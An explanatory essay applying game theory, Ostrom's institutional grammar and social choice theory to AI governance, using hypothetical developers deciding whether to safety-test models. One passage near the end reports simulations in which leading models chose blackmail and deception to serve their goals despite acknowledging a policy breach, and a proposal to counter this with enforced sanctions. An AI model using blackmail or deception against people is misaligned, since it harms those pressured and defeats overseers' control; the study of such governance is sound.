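# How Players, Rules, Payoffs and Enforcement Shape Governance Outcomes

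## The parts of a collective decision

A collective decision is one whose result depends on the choices of several people or organisations. Elections and treaties are collective decisions, and so is the spread of a safety practice among rival firms, even if the firms never meet. Three fields of economics and political science study such decisions. Social choice theorists ask which results a group ought to want, given what its members want. Mechanism designers look for rules that would produce those results. Political economists study which rules people adopt and why some last.

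The three fields share a vocabulary, most of it from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what others will do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern first formulated the theory in general terms in 1944, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*. Students of governance use game theory mainly to divide a decision into its parts: who is involved, what each of them may do, what follows from their choices, and how much each of them likes the result. Anyone unhappy with the result can then ask which part to change.

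### Two developers and one test

A player is a person or organisation whose choices affect the outcome. A strategy is a player's complete plan of what to do in each situation that may arise, so a single move in chess is only part of a strategy. An outcome is what physically happens, described without saying who likes it. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome.

In a hypothetical case, two AI developers, A and B, each have a new model close to release. Each must decide whether to test its model for dangerous behaviour first, without knowing the other's choice. Testing takes time, so a developer that skips it while the other tests reaches the market first. The table gives A's payoff and then B's. The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate the stakes of any real firm.

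| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A skips | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 0 by testing and 2 by skipping. Skipping is better for A whatever B does, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so skipping is dominant for B too. Both skip and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both tested.

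The same result follows from a more widely applicable idea, the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. It is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. "Both test" is not an equilibrium, because either developer can move from 3 to 4 by skipping. The two outcomes in which one developer tests alone are not equilibria either, because the lone tester can move from 0 to 2 by skipping. "Both skip" is an equilibrium, because a developer who switches to testing falls from 2 to 0, and it is the only one in the table. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and here both developers would be better off if both tested.

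This is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same four payoffs for two robbery suspects: 4 for going free, 3 for two years in prison, 2 for five years and 0 for ten. Confessing corresponds to skipping the test.

Neither making promises nor taking turns would get the developers to test in a single encounter. Suppose they promise each other to test. If A believes B's promise, A can get 4 instead of 3 by breaking its own, and B knows this. Game theorists call such promises cheap talk because nobody can enforce them. Now suppose A moves first and B sees what A does. If A tests, B gets 3 by testing and 4 by skipping, so B skips and A gets 0. If A skips, B gets 0 by testing and 2 by skipping, so B skips and A gets 2. Working backwards from B's replies, A skips because 2 is better than 0.

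The dilemma is unusually easy to solve because each player has a dominant strategy. In most games, players must form expectations about each other, which makes predictions less certain. As long as no player is weighing probabilities, only the order of the payoffs matters, so replacing the 4 with 400 would not change the reasoning above.

### A game and a game form

The payoff table combines facts about what happens when each developer tests or skips with how the developers feel about those results. The philosopher Allan Gibbard separated the two while proving a theorem about voting. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, defined a game form as a game without utilities attached to outcomes, where utility is the economist's word for the value that a payoff measures. Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, quotes a fuller definition, in which a game form is "any scheme which makes an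 outcome depend on individual actions". Economists usually call this a mechanism.

*But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007) illustrates the distinction between outcomes and payoffs with the American presidential election of 2000. The outcome was the election of George W. Bush, an objective fact. The payoffs were how people felt about it, which varied from voter to voter.

In symbols, following Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, a game form has three components:

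- a set of players, N;
- for each player i, a set of permitted strategies, Cᵢ;
- an outcome function, g : C → Y, where C is the set of all strategy profiles (one strategy for each player) and Y is the set of possible outcomes.

For the two developers, N = {A, B} and each strategy set is {test, skip}. The set Y contains four outcomes, one of which is "A releases an untested model first and B releases a tested one later". The function g assigns that outcome to the profile (skip, test), which lists A's choice first.

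To turn the game form into a game, add for each player a utility function uᵢ : Y → ℝ, which gives every outcome a number. A player's payoff from a strategy profile c is then

Uᵢ(c) = uᵢ(g(c)).

Players choose strategies, the outcome function turns the strategies into an outcome, and the utility function turns the outcome into a payoff. In the example, U_A(skip, test) = 4 because g maps that profile to A's early release, which A values at 4.

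Some questions about an institution can be answered from the game form alone. *Power in Game Forms* (Miller, 2007) defines power as the capacity to bring about outcomes or rule them out, which anyone can work out from the rules without knowing what the players want. Each developer can rule out "both test" by skipping, but neither can bring it about alone. This would still be true if both developers were devoted to safety, although they would then not want to rule it out.

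According to Hurwicz, legislation can change the game form directly but can change payoff functions only through the game form. Suppose a legislature bars untested models from the market. The strategy "skip" now leads to no release, so the outcome function g has changed. Each owner's payoff function Uᵢ also changes because it depends on g, even though the owners' preferences stay the same. If each owner would rather release a tested model than be shut out of the market, whether or not a rival's model is also there, testing becomes the dominant strategy. A law that only declared safety important would change neither the strategy sets nor the outcome function, so both developers would keep skipping tests unless the law changed the owners' preferences.

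All of this assumes that a barred model stays off the market. Hurwicz distinguishes the "legal game", which includes only permitted strategies, from the "true game", which also includes illegal ones.

### What the rule-maker cannot choose

The split between rules and preferences is part of a broader one that Hurwicz makes in economic models. He calls preferences, endowments (the resources each player starts with) and technology the environment. The strategy sets and the outcome function, which people can redesign, make up the institution, meaning the rules of the game rather than an organisation such as a ministry or a firm. Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018), in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, trace this separation to a 1962 paper and count it as Hurwicz's first conceptual contribution. They add that a mechanism is defined for a whole class of environments. A rule-maker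 seldom knows exactly what the players want, and what they want may change while the rule remains in force.

The example of the two developers shows how much can depend on this. Under the original rule, anyone may skip testing, and the payoffs can be read as sums. A tested model is worth 3 to its developer and an untested one is worth 2. Reaching the market first adds 2, and coming second subtracts 3. A lone skipper therefore gets 2 + 2 = 4, and a lone tester gets 3 − 3 = 0, as before. The next table varies what the owners care about. In every row, both developers have the same kind of owner, the game form is the same, and the payoffs are 3 each if both test and 2 each if both skip.

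| What the owners care about besides the model | Lone skipper gets | Lone tester gets | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being first and not being second | 4 | 0 | Both skip |
| Only not being second | 2 | 0 | Both test, or both skip |
| Neither | 2 | 3 | Both test |

Owners of the last kind test without any law, since testing gives them 3 and skipping gives them 2 whatever the rival does. An observer who saw only such firms might conclude that voluntary testing works, but it fails completely between owners of the first kind. If one developer has an owner of the first kind and the other has an owner of the last, each has a dominant strategy, so the first skips testing and the second tests.

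The middle row is harder to predict because each developer wants to test if it expects the other to test, and to skip if it expects the other to skip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a friendlier game with two equilibria, one worth 10 to each player and the other worth 1, in which players get nothing if their choices don't match. Sensible players would surely settle on the better equilibrium in that game, although the definition of Nash equilibrium doesn't favour it. The developers can be less sure of reaching their better equilibrium, because skipping gives an owner 2 whatever the rival does, while testing gives 3 if the rival tests and 0 if it skips. An owner who is unsure what the rival will do may well take the certain 2.

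### Plott's equation

Charles Plott, an economist who pioneered laboratory experiments on committees and voting, compressed the argument into one line. He called it the "fundamental equation" in *The Application of Laboratory Experimental Methods to Public Choice* (1979), and Hersch and Houser, in *From Models to Experiments; James Buchanan and Charles Plott*, give it as

preferences ∘ institutions ∘ physical possibilities = outcomes.

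The small circle means that the three things combine, not that they are multiplied, so nobody can work out the outcome from one of them alone. Physical possibilities should be considered separately. For example, if no known test can detect the danger in a new model, neither a strict law nor a conscientious owner can make "both test and both release a safe model" a feasible outcome.

Political scientists often use a shorter version with only preferences and institutions on the left. LegBranch's *Things Institutionalists Know that You Should* (2011) explains it with five friends in a car who are choosing a restaurant. Two want seafood, one wants ribs, one wants Tex-Mex, and the driver is a vegan. If the option with the most votes wins, they eat seafood. If an option needs a majority, none wins at first, and they keep driving until someone gives way. If the driver decides, they go to a vegan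 restaurant. The result changes with the rule even though the friends' preferences stay the same, whereas in the developers example it changed with the preferences under a single rule.

LegBranch applies the same reasoning to the 2000 election, which it says would have gone the other way under a national popular vote, even with voters' preferences unchanged. The example is slightly oversimplified, because candidates plan their campaigns around the rules, and some citizens consider whether their state is close when deciding whether to vote. Changing the rule changes people's strategies as well as how officials count the ballots, so the votes cast under one rule are an uncertain guide to the result under another.

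Plott wanted to use the equation to study politics through laboratory experiments. Researchers can rarely observe people's preferences outside a laboratory, so they can rarely tell which model of a committee is right. In a laboratory, they can create preferences by paying people different sums for different results. To treat the findings as evidence about politics, Plott needed two assumptions, which Hersch and Houser set out. The first is that a form of organisation works the same way wherever its members' preferences came from, as long as the preferences themselves stay the same. The second is that the relation between preferences, institutions and outcomes does not depend on what the group is choosing between.

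In a study published in 1978, Morris Fiorina and Plott ran such an experiment with five-member committees that decided by majority rule, with little other procedure and no side meetings. Where an equilibrium existed and members felt strongly about the result, the committees chose what the equilibrium model predicted, although Fiorina and Plott admitted they had expected the formal models to fail. This is good evidence that equilibrium reasoning can describe real people, but weaker evidence about a legislature because, as Fiorina and Plott recognised, members who expect to meet again may vote with later decisions in mind.

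The equation also needs a theory of how players choose, which it does not include. Nash equilibrium is one such theory, but it sometimes allows two outcomes, as in the middle row of the owners' table. Myerson considers this realistic, at least for constitutions, because he thinks tradition and shared expectations determine which of several possible orders people follow.

In practice, the people who write rules may not know the outcome function. Postlewaite and Schmeidler use the drafting of the United States constitution as an example. The earlier central authority had relied on voluntary contributions from the states, and free riding had crippled it. Delegates knew this, but many also feared a central government with too much power. They argued largely about what results a given set of rules would bring, rather than which results they preferred. They could not list every action open to future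 officials or say what would follow from each. Academic papers on mechanism design avoid this problem by specifying the game form exactly. Drafters of an AI testing law could not do the same, since they would have to guess which tests developers will invent and what counts as passing one.

### Three questions about the same table

Social choice theorists start with the outcomes and ask which are desirable. They use a social choice rule, which states the desirable outcomes for each set of individual preferences. With the original payoffs, "both test" is clearly better than "both skip", because both developers prefer it. Comparing "both test" with "A alone skips" is harder, because A prefers the second and B the first. "Both test" has the higher total payoff, 6 to 4, and the higher minimum payoff, 3 to 0. But both comparisons require a common scale for A's and B's payoffs, and payoffs that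 only rank outcomes have no common scale. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem is about the limits of combining individual rankings into a group ranking. The answer also depends on whose preferences count. The table leaves out the public's payoffs, though the public would live with an untested model without having chosen anything.

Mechanism designers start with the desirable outcome and search for a game form that delivers it. In *Mechanism Design Theory*, Eric Maskin (2008), who shared the Nobel prize with Hurwicz, calls the field the engineering side of economic theory. Maskin worked out when it is possible to build a mechanism whose equilibrium outcomes match the desirable ones. In the example, the aim is "both test", and a good rule should achieve it for every kind of owner, since officials cannot see which kind they face. The ban on untested models does so, provided it holds and every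 owner would rather release a tested model than none. The search is harder when the right outcome depends on something only the players know, though a theorem called the revelation principle narrows it.

Political economists ask whether anyone would enact the rule. Riker (1980), in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, contrasts political scientists who study people's values and tastes with an older tradition that studied institutions. Political economists need to study both, and they also need an account of power. Moe, in *Power and Political Institutions*, objects that rational choice theorists tend to describe institutions as cooperation that benefits everyone, when many benefit some people and harm others, depending on who could impose their will.

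Take, for example, the mixed pair of developers. Without a law, the owner who wants to be first skips testing and gets 4, while the owner who does not care about the order tests and gets 3. A law that made both test would give each of them 3. The first owner would lose 1 and so has a reason to lobby against the law, while the second would gain nothing and has no reason to lobby for it. Pressure to pass the law would have to come from people other than these two owners.

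## Who may do what, and under which rules

A game form is defined by its players, their permitted strategies and an outcome function. Someone who has to repair an institution needs more detail, because one outcome function can combine a voting rule, a licensing scheme and a secrecy clause. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist known for her studies of shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, spent three decades developing a more detailed breakdown with colleagues at Indiana University. They called it the Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD) framework.

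### The action situation

Ostrom (2005), in *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, uses the term "action situation" for any case in which two or more people face a set of possible actions that jointly produce outcomes. Examples include buyers and sellers in a market and heads of state negotiating a treaty. Every action situation has seven parts, and each part has its own type of rule. The last column of the table gives Ostrom's default conditions, which hold when nobody has made a rule of that type.

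| Part | Type of rule | What the rule settles | Default without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | Position | Which roles exist | There is one role |
| Participants | Boundary | Who may enter or leave a role, and how | Anyone can hold it |
| Actions | Choice | What someone in a role must, must not or may do | People can do anything physically possible |
| Control | Aggregation | Whose decisions count, and how they combine | Each person acts independently |
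| Information | Information | Who may or must tell what to whom | Anyone can communicate anything by any channel they have |
| Costs and benefits | Payoff | Which rewards and sanctions follow | People keep what they can obtain and defend |
| Outcomes | Scope | Which results must, must not or may come about | Any physically possible result can come about |

Ostrom calls a player a "participant." A position is a slot that a participant fills, such as voter, judge or chair. One person can hold two positions, and a position can outlast everyone who has held it.

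Payoff rules assign external rewards and sanctions, such as salaries and fines. The name is slightly misleading because these rewards and sanctions are part of the outcome, and how much a firm minds paying a fine still depends on its preferences.

Ostrom uses an example called the Snatch Game to show how the rules work together. One household has ten chickens and another has ten sacks of potatoes. Ten units of a single good are worth 10 to a household, while five of each are worth 15, so both would gain by swapping half. The first household decides whether to offer five chickens. If it does, the second can refuse, trade, or grab the chickens and keep its potatoes, which would leave the second household with 20 and the first with 5. With no rules and no scruples, the second household would grab the chickens, so the first makes no offer and both stay at 10.

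A common recommendation would be to introduce private property. Ostrom counts seven rules in even a rudimentary version. One creates the positions of trader and judge, and two determine who may fill them. Three specify what traders and the judge may or must do, and the last requires both sides to agree to a trade. A household whose chickens are stolen can then go to the judge, who must return them and confiscate the thief's potatoes. Grabbing the chickens would leave the second household with 0, so it trades and both households get 15.

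That prediction depends on the word "must". If the judge can let a thief off and is the brother of the head of the second household, that household may still decide to grab.

### Rules for making rules

People also make rules in action situations, which Ostrom divides into three levels. At the operational level, people act directly on the world, as fishers do when they decide how much to catch. At the collective-choice level, they make the rules for operational decisions. At the constitutional level, they decide who may take part in collective choices and by what procedure.

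A developer deciding whether to test its model acts at the operational level. Legislators debating a testing law act at the collective-choice level, as do company directors adopting a release policy. The constitutional level includes the rules for electing the legislators and the company charter that determines who appoints the directors.

The same people can act at several levels. Ostrom imagines one groundwater pumper telling another that their race to withdraw water will leave them both worse off, and proposing that they change the rules. Two AI developers would make the same shift if they stopped deciding separately whether to test and started drafting a common standard. Rules at deeper levels are usually harder to change, which makes people's expectations of each other more stable.

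The rules that people follow may differ from the ones on paper. *Background on the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework* (Ostrom, 2011) defines working rules as those participants would cite if asked to justify their actions to one another. Participants may not think of them as rules, so researchers have to spend time on site to discover them. Suppose a developer's handbook requires a test, but engineers skip it near a deadline and their colleagues accept "we were late" as a good reason. The working rule then permits skipping the test near a deadline, and an analyst who had read only the handbook would leave that option out of the analysis.

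### A grammar of institutions

Sentences that express rules have a common structure. *A Grammar of Institutions* (Crawford and Ostrom, 1995) divides institutional statements into shared strategies, norms and rules, according to how many of five elements they contain. The grammar is nicknamed ADICO, after the initials of the elements, with an I for "aim".

| Element | What it specifies | Example |
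|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Whom the statement covers | Developers of frontier models (the most capable of their time) |
| Deontic | Whether they must, must not or may | must |
| Aim | The action or outcome | test each new model for dangerous behaviour |
| Conditions | When and where it applies | before release |
| Or else | The sanction for a breach | or else the regulator will fine them |

A shared strategy has attributes, an aim and conditions. Adding a deontic turns it into a norm, and adding an "or else" turns the norm into a rule. The testing requirement in the three forms is:

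- Shared strategy: Developers of frontier models test each new model for dangerous behaviour before release.
- Norm: Developers of frontier models must test each new model for dangerous behaviour before release.
- Rule: Developers of frontier models must test each new model for dangerous behaviour before release, or else the regulator will fine them.

By this definition, a statute that imposes a duty but no penalty contains only a norm, despite its legal form.

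A shared strategy involves no duty, so people follow it only while it suits them. With the two developers' original payoffs, skipping tests is the dominant choice, so a shared strategy of testing would soon collapse. It could survive between owners who care only about not being second.

Breaking a norm carries an internal or social penalty, which Ostrom represents with a delta parameter, δ. If the penalty is the same for both developers, skipping is worth 4 − δ when the rival tests and 2 − δ when the rival skips, while testing is still worth 3 and 0 in those two cases. If δ is below 1, both developers skip as before. If it is between 1 and 2, "both test" and "both skip" are both equilibria. If it is above 2, testing is the dominant strategy. A norm can therefore lead both developers to test without a regulator, but a weak one does not change what they do.

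The "or else" can make up for a weak norm. Suppose δ is only 0.5, and the regulator always fines a developer 2 for skipping. Together, δ and the fine lower the payoff from skipping by 2.5, to 1.5 if the rival tests and −0.5 if the rival skips, so testing is dominant. However, the regulator has to actually impose the fine, because Ostrom defines rules as shared understandings about *enforced* prescriptions.

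### One release decision

Developer A has so far been a single player. Ostrom allows an analyst to treat an organisation that way, but participants inside and around the company also take part in the decision to release a model. In this invented version, they hold five positions.

| Position | Who holds it | What they may do | What they know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A's executives | Commission or skip a test, and propose a release | All of A's own findings and any outside report |
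| Board | Four directors chosen by shareholders | Vote to stop a release | What the executives tell them |
| Outside evaluator | A firm that the executives choose and pay | Test the model if asked | What the executives let it examine |
| Regulator | A government agency | Request documents after a release | What A publishes |
| User | Anyone who signs up | Use the model or avoid it | What A publishes |

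A release goes ahead unless a majority of the board votes to stop it. There is no penalty for skipping a test and no limit on a released model's capabilities. The executives have the payoffs from the original table, so they propose to release the model untested. Each change below starts from these rules.

Suppose the company creates a safety officer position and changes nothing else. The officer can write memos, but has no vote and no right to see the evaluator's report. The other players have the same moves and payoffs as before, so the company still releases the model untested.

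A new boundary rule could let the regulator choose the evaluator from a list of licensed firms. An evaluator that reported bad news would then no longer risk losing A's next contract. But if A may still skip the test, the evaluator's independence makes no difference for a model it never tests. Licensing can also have side effects. In Ostrom's example, New York taxis need a medallion from the city to pick up customers. Limiting the number of medallions raises both the cost of entering the trade and the profits of those already in it, and passengers may wait longer. A short list of evaluators could likewise make tests slower and more expensive.

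A choice rule could require or allow the regulator to act before a model is released. If the regulator *must* stop every untested model, executives cannot release one without testing it, so those who would rather sell a tested model than none will test. If the regulator only *may* stop untested models, executives have to guess whether it will, as the household with a brother on the bench does.

The aggregation rule matters when the board is divided. Suppose two directors want to stop the release and two want to allow it. Under the starting rule, the model is released because stopping it takes a majority. If a release needed a majority in favour, the same votes would block it. Ostrom describes experiments by David Grether, Mark Isaac and Charles Plott in which groups had to agree unanimously on how to share out airport landing slots. The experimenters varied what would happen if a group failed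 to agree: the existing allocation would continue, chance would decide, or slots would pass from those with the most to those with few or none. This fallback strongly influenced the allocations the groups chose.

An information rule could require every developer to publish its test report or admit that it has none. Suppose enough users then avoid untested models that a lone skipper no longer gains 2 by being first, but a lone tester still loses 3 by being second. The payoff from skipping alone falls from 4 to 2, and the developers now have two equilibria, "both test" and "both skip", instead of one.

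A payoff rule could make developers compensate users for harm caused by untested models. Every move would remain legal, but the developers' executives would have to count some of the users' losses as their own.

A scope rule could forbid the release of any model that gives useful help in making a biological weapon. Developers would choose how to meet it, perhaps by filtering the training data or restricting access. A choice rule would instead tell them which test to run. Ostrom cites a workshop in Washington where many officials liked the idea of regulating by results but found it difficult to move away from regulating conduct. Results are harder to measure than conduct, which may be a serious problem with AI. A regulator who cannot measure how dangerous a model is may still be able to check whether the developer ran a test.

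Changing one rule at a time is a useful exercise but a risky guide to reform. *The IAD Framework in Action* warns analysts who change one factor in an action situation to account for the resulting changes in closely related ones. Suppose A's directors adopt a policy that no untested model may leave the company. This solves the problem within A, but A is also in a game with B, which still skips its test, so A's payoff falls from 2 to 0 and B's rises from 2 to 4. The directors would then have a reason to drop the policy, or to lobby for a law that also covers B.

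### Applications to AI

In an early test of the seven rule types, *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) used them to study how hospital doctors in England and Wales oversee one another's decisions and how AI might affect this. Policy documents often call for a "human in the loop", meaning a person who can step in before an AI system does harm. Morgan and colleagues found that a team usually oversees clinical decisions, with senior doctors questioning junior ones about their reasoning.

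By going through each type of rule, Morgan and colleagues made several observations that would otherwise be easy to miss. Under boundary rules, doctors qualify for senior positions partly by doing routine work. If AI takes over that work, future seniors may lack the experience to notice its mistakes. Under payoff rules, senior doctors benefit from training juniors but may have less reason to spend time overseeing a new AI system. Under position rules, the health service paid some digital specialists on clerical scales and had few of them in senior posts. Morgan and colleagues relied mainly on existing literature and call for further empirical research, so their points about AI are well-informed hypotheses.

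The evidence on how AI developers write rules for themselves is more systematic. Qiu, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *From Collaboration to Regulation*, examined 109 documents from PyTorch, TensorFlow and Paddle, three open-source projects that make software for building AI models. They sorted the contents into 17 themes under the seven rule types and traced their history through more than 1,700 recorded changes. Rules about everyday work, such as how to submit code, generally appeared earlier and changed more often. Many rules about roles and hierarchy appeared later, changed less and varied more between projects.

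This resembles Ostrom's claim that deeper rules change more slowly, although a rule about roles is not necessarily a constitutional one. The study examines documents, so it cannot show which rules contributors followed or whether the rules improved the software.

*Computational Identification of Regulatory Statements in EU Legislation* (2025) used the grammar to help computers find the sentences in EU law that impose an obligation on a specific party. EU legislation often spreads the grammar's five elements over several sentences, so a program that reads each sentence separately could mistake a rule for a norm when the penalty comes in a later sentence.

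The grammar also helps make sense of a proposal for governing AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little human intervention. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations in which leading models chose blackmail and deception when these served their goals, even while acknowledging that they were breaking a policy. In the grammar's terms, the policy was a norm with too small a delta. The paper proposes to back explicit norms with rewards and with sanctions, which would supply the missing "or else". Both would be applied through a "governance graph", a formal description of who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized and how evidence is reviewed. The aim is to make compliance an agent's best response whatever its internal goals.

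A sanction deters an agent only if the agent cares about what it would lose. Pierucci and colleagues argue that models may develop goals their developers do not know about. If so, the designers of the sanctions may not know what would count as a penalty or how large it has to be.

Some recent proposals draw on a different part of Ostrom's work, the eight design principles she identified in long-lasting systems for managing shared resources. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) applies them to AI agents inside companies, and *Governance by Design* (2026) to societies of agents across the internet. The second paper leaves the more detailed IAD framework for future work.

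### Classifying and predicting

The seven rule types don't predict what anyone will do. In the release case, every prediction came from assumptions about payoffs and how players respond to them, so a critic could reasonably say that the framework only sorts rules into categories.

Ostrom would accept much of this, because she separates frameworks from theories and models. A framework lists the elements an analyst should consider and provides a common language for them. A theory identifies which elements matter for a given question and makes general assumptions about them. A model uses precise assumptions about a few variables to derive predictions. In the developers example, the seven parts belong to the framework, game theory is the theory, and the table with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 is a model.

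The strength of a prediction depends on the situation as well as the model. Ostrom expects strong predictions when people meet once, have full information and face tight constraints. Models also predict overuse of a fishery or forest that is open to everyone, and field and laboratory studies support this where users cannot communicate or change the rules. Predictions are weaker in communities with norms of fairness, where people can talk and learn. In laboratory experiments, letting people communicate generally improves their joint results. In the field, a few meetings usually make no difference, but repeated meetings do.

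The drawback of this defence is that a failed prediction counts against a theory or a model but not against the framework, which is compatible with many theories. The framework has to be judged by whether it helps people notice things they would otherwise miss. By that standard, the landing-slot experiments count in its favour. Ostrom observes that very few theorists who write about unanimity state what happens if people fail to agree, although this may be their most important assumption. An analyst who worked through the aggregation rules would have to state it.

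The classification is less tidy than it looks in the table. Ostrom describes choice rules and scope rules as "all other" categories, which hold the remaining rules about actions and outcomes, respectively. Many ecologists also found the framework of little use because it divided the social world into many variables but grouped everything else under "the biophysical world". Ostrom and her colleagues responded by developing a broader framework for social-ecological systems.

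Even with a good model, people could not find the best set of rules by comparing every possible set. Just ten versions of each of the seven rule types would give ten million combinations, and the effect of each rule may depend on the others. Ostrom concludes that optimal design is out of reach and that people should treat every policy as an experiment, monitoring its results and adapting it as they learn.

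## What voting rules can and cannot achieve

When people disagree, an institution's aggregation rule is often a vote. Social choice theorists have proved that no voting rule has all the properties a reasonable person might want, and the simplest example has only three voters.

### A majority that goes in circles

Suppose the three directors of an AI developer must choose a policy for a new model. They can release it to everyone (R), delay it (D) or restrict it to approved users (X).

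| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | R | D | X |
| Director 2 | D | X | R |
| Director 3 | X | R | D |

The three directors compare two policies at a time. Directors 1 and 3 prefer R to D, so R beats D. Directors 1 and 2 prefer D to X, so D beats X. If the majority's preferences were consistent, R would then beat X, but Directors 2 and 3 prefer X to R, so X wins. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each director's ranking is consistent. Whichever policy the board picks, two of the three directors prefer the same alternative.

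Political scientists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in the eighteenth century. None of the policies is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in pairwise votes. If the board votes on one pair and then puts the winner against the remaining policy, the result depends on which pair comes first, so whoever sets the agenda has power over the result.

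Many voting rules produce a winner even when there is a cycle, but the winner may depend on the rule. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters, shown here with the options renamed.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | R-D-X |
| 4 | R-X-D |
| 9 | D-X-R |
| 4 | X-R-D |
| 2 | X-D-R |

- The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. X wins with 25 points, ahead of D with 24 and R with 20.
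- Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is X, and passes its ballots to the voters' next choices. R then beats D by 12 to 11.
- Ranked pairs looks at the majorities. R beats D by 1 vote, D beats X by 3 and X beats R by 7. The rule ignores the narrowest of these majorities, which leaves D on top.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could turn individual rankings into a satisfactory collective ranking. He set out conditions that look modest:

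- Any rankings: the rule works whatever rankings the voters have.
- Consistency: the collective ranking compares every pair of options and contains no cycles.
- Unanimity: if every voter prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how voters rank those two.
- No dictator: no voter gets their way on every pair regardless of what the others want.

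Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of voters. Pairwise majority voting fails on consistency, as the directors found, and the Borda count fails on independence. In the example with 23 voters, X beats D by 25 points to 24 and R comes last, but if R dropped out, D would beat X by 13 to 10.

The conditions conflict because independence makes the rule settle each pair separately, while consistency requires the results to fit together. The proof uses the directors' three rankings. It starts with a bloc of voters that always gets its way when its members agree. At least one such bloc exists, since unanimity gives this power to all the voters together. The proof then splits the bloc into two groups. The first group ranks R-D-X, the second ranks D-X-R, and any voters outside the bloc rank X-R-D.

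The whole bloc prefers D to X, so the collective ranking places D above X. If it also places R above X, the first half of the bloc has prevailed over everyone else, because only that half prefers R to X. If it does not, R ranks no higher than X, so D must rank above R for the ranking to be consistent. The second half has then prevailed over everyone else, because only that half prefers D to R. By independence, whichever half prevailed would prevail again on the same pair wherever voters placed the third option.

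That half can also prevail on other pairs. Suppose it prevailed on R over X, and its members now rank D-R-X while everyone else puts both D and X above R. The collective ranking puts D above R because every voter does, and R above X as before. It therefore puts D above X, however the other voters compare those two. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs. Every bloc of two or more voters that always gets its way therefore contains a smaller one that does too, and splitting blocs repeatedly leaves a single voter, who is a dictator.

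### Why voters have reason to lie

Arrow's theorem takes voters' rankings as given, but voters can misreport them. A rule is strategyproof if honesty is a dominant strategy for every voter, whatever their preferences. Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that when at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rules that pick a single winner without using chance are dictatorships.

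Suppose the directors each name one policy, and R is the default if they tie. Honest votes produce a three-way tie, so R, Director 2's last choice, wins. If Director 2 votes for X instead of D, X wins, which is Director 2's second choice.

Strategic voting can also backfire, because a strategic voter has to guess what the others will do. Under the Borda count, X wins by one point if the nine voters who rank D-X-R vote honestly. If two of them claim to rank D-R-X, X falls to 23 points, R rises to 22 and D wins with 24. If all nine do it, R, their last choice, wins with 29 points.

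The two D supporters changed the result between D and X by moving R, which is possible only because the Borda count violates independence. The two theorems are connected because voters can exploit a rule that lets a third option affect the result between two others.

Gibbard's version of the theorem applies to any game form with at least three possible outcomes, so redesigning the ballot would not avoid the problem. However, it shows only that some voter could gain by voting strategically in some situation, not how often such situations arise or whether the voter would notice.

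### Ways out and their prices

Neither theorem applies to a choice between two options, where a simple majority vote is both consistent and strategyproof, but someone has to reduce the list to two. With three or more options, there are several ways to relax the theorems' conditions.

**Single-peaked preferences.** Suppose the policies lie on a line from most to least open: R, X, D. Preferences are single-peaked if each voter has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The middle option is then never anyone's last choice. The directors' rankings don't fit this pattern however the policies are ordered, because each policy is some director's last choice. If Director 1 ranked R-X-D instead, X would beat both R and D by 2 to 1.

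The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that this holds generally. With single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite beats every other option. The median voter and everyone to the right prefer it to anything on its left, and the median voter and everyone to the left prefer it to anything on its right. Choosing the median is also strategyproof, since voters can move it only by claiming a favourite on the far side of it, which moves it further from their true favourite.

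Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with three people who think an answer deserves ratings of 3, 6 and 6. The mean is 5. If the first person reports 0, the mean drops to 4, closer to what that person wants, but the median stays at 6.

This result requires people to disagree along a single dimension. If the directors also disagreed about how closely to monitor users, a majority winner would exist only in special cases. The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel.

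**Richer information.** Ratings can break the directors' cycle. Suppose they rate the policies out of 10 as follows.

| | R | D | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Director 2 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Director 3 | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 24 | 13 |

D wins, but only if a 10 from one director means the same as a 10 from another. Ratings also give directors a reason to exaggerate. Director 3 prefers R to D and can make R win by reporting 10 for R and 0 for D, which changes the totals to 20 for R and 19 for D. Ratings therefore avoid Arrow's theorem but are still subject to Gibbard's.

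If the board draws one ballot at random and follows it, no voter has a reason to lie about their preferences. In the larger example, this rule, called random dictatorship, would give R an 8 in 23 chance of winning, D a 9 in 23 chance and X a 6 in 23 chance. However, a policy with only one supporter can win, and a compromise that everyone ranks second has no chance.

A maximal lottery sets the odds so that no other option or lottery would beat it on average in pairwise votes. In the same example, the odds are 7 in 11 for D, 3 in 11 for R and 1 in 11 for X. If there were a Condorcet winner, it would be certain to win. But voters can again sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

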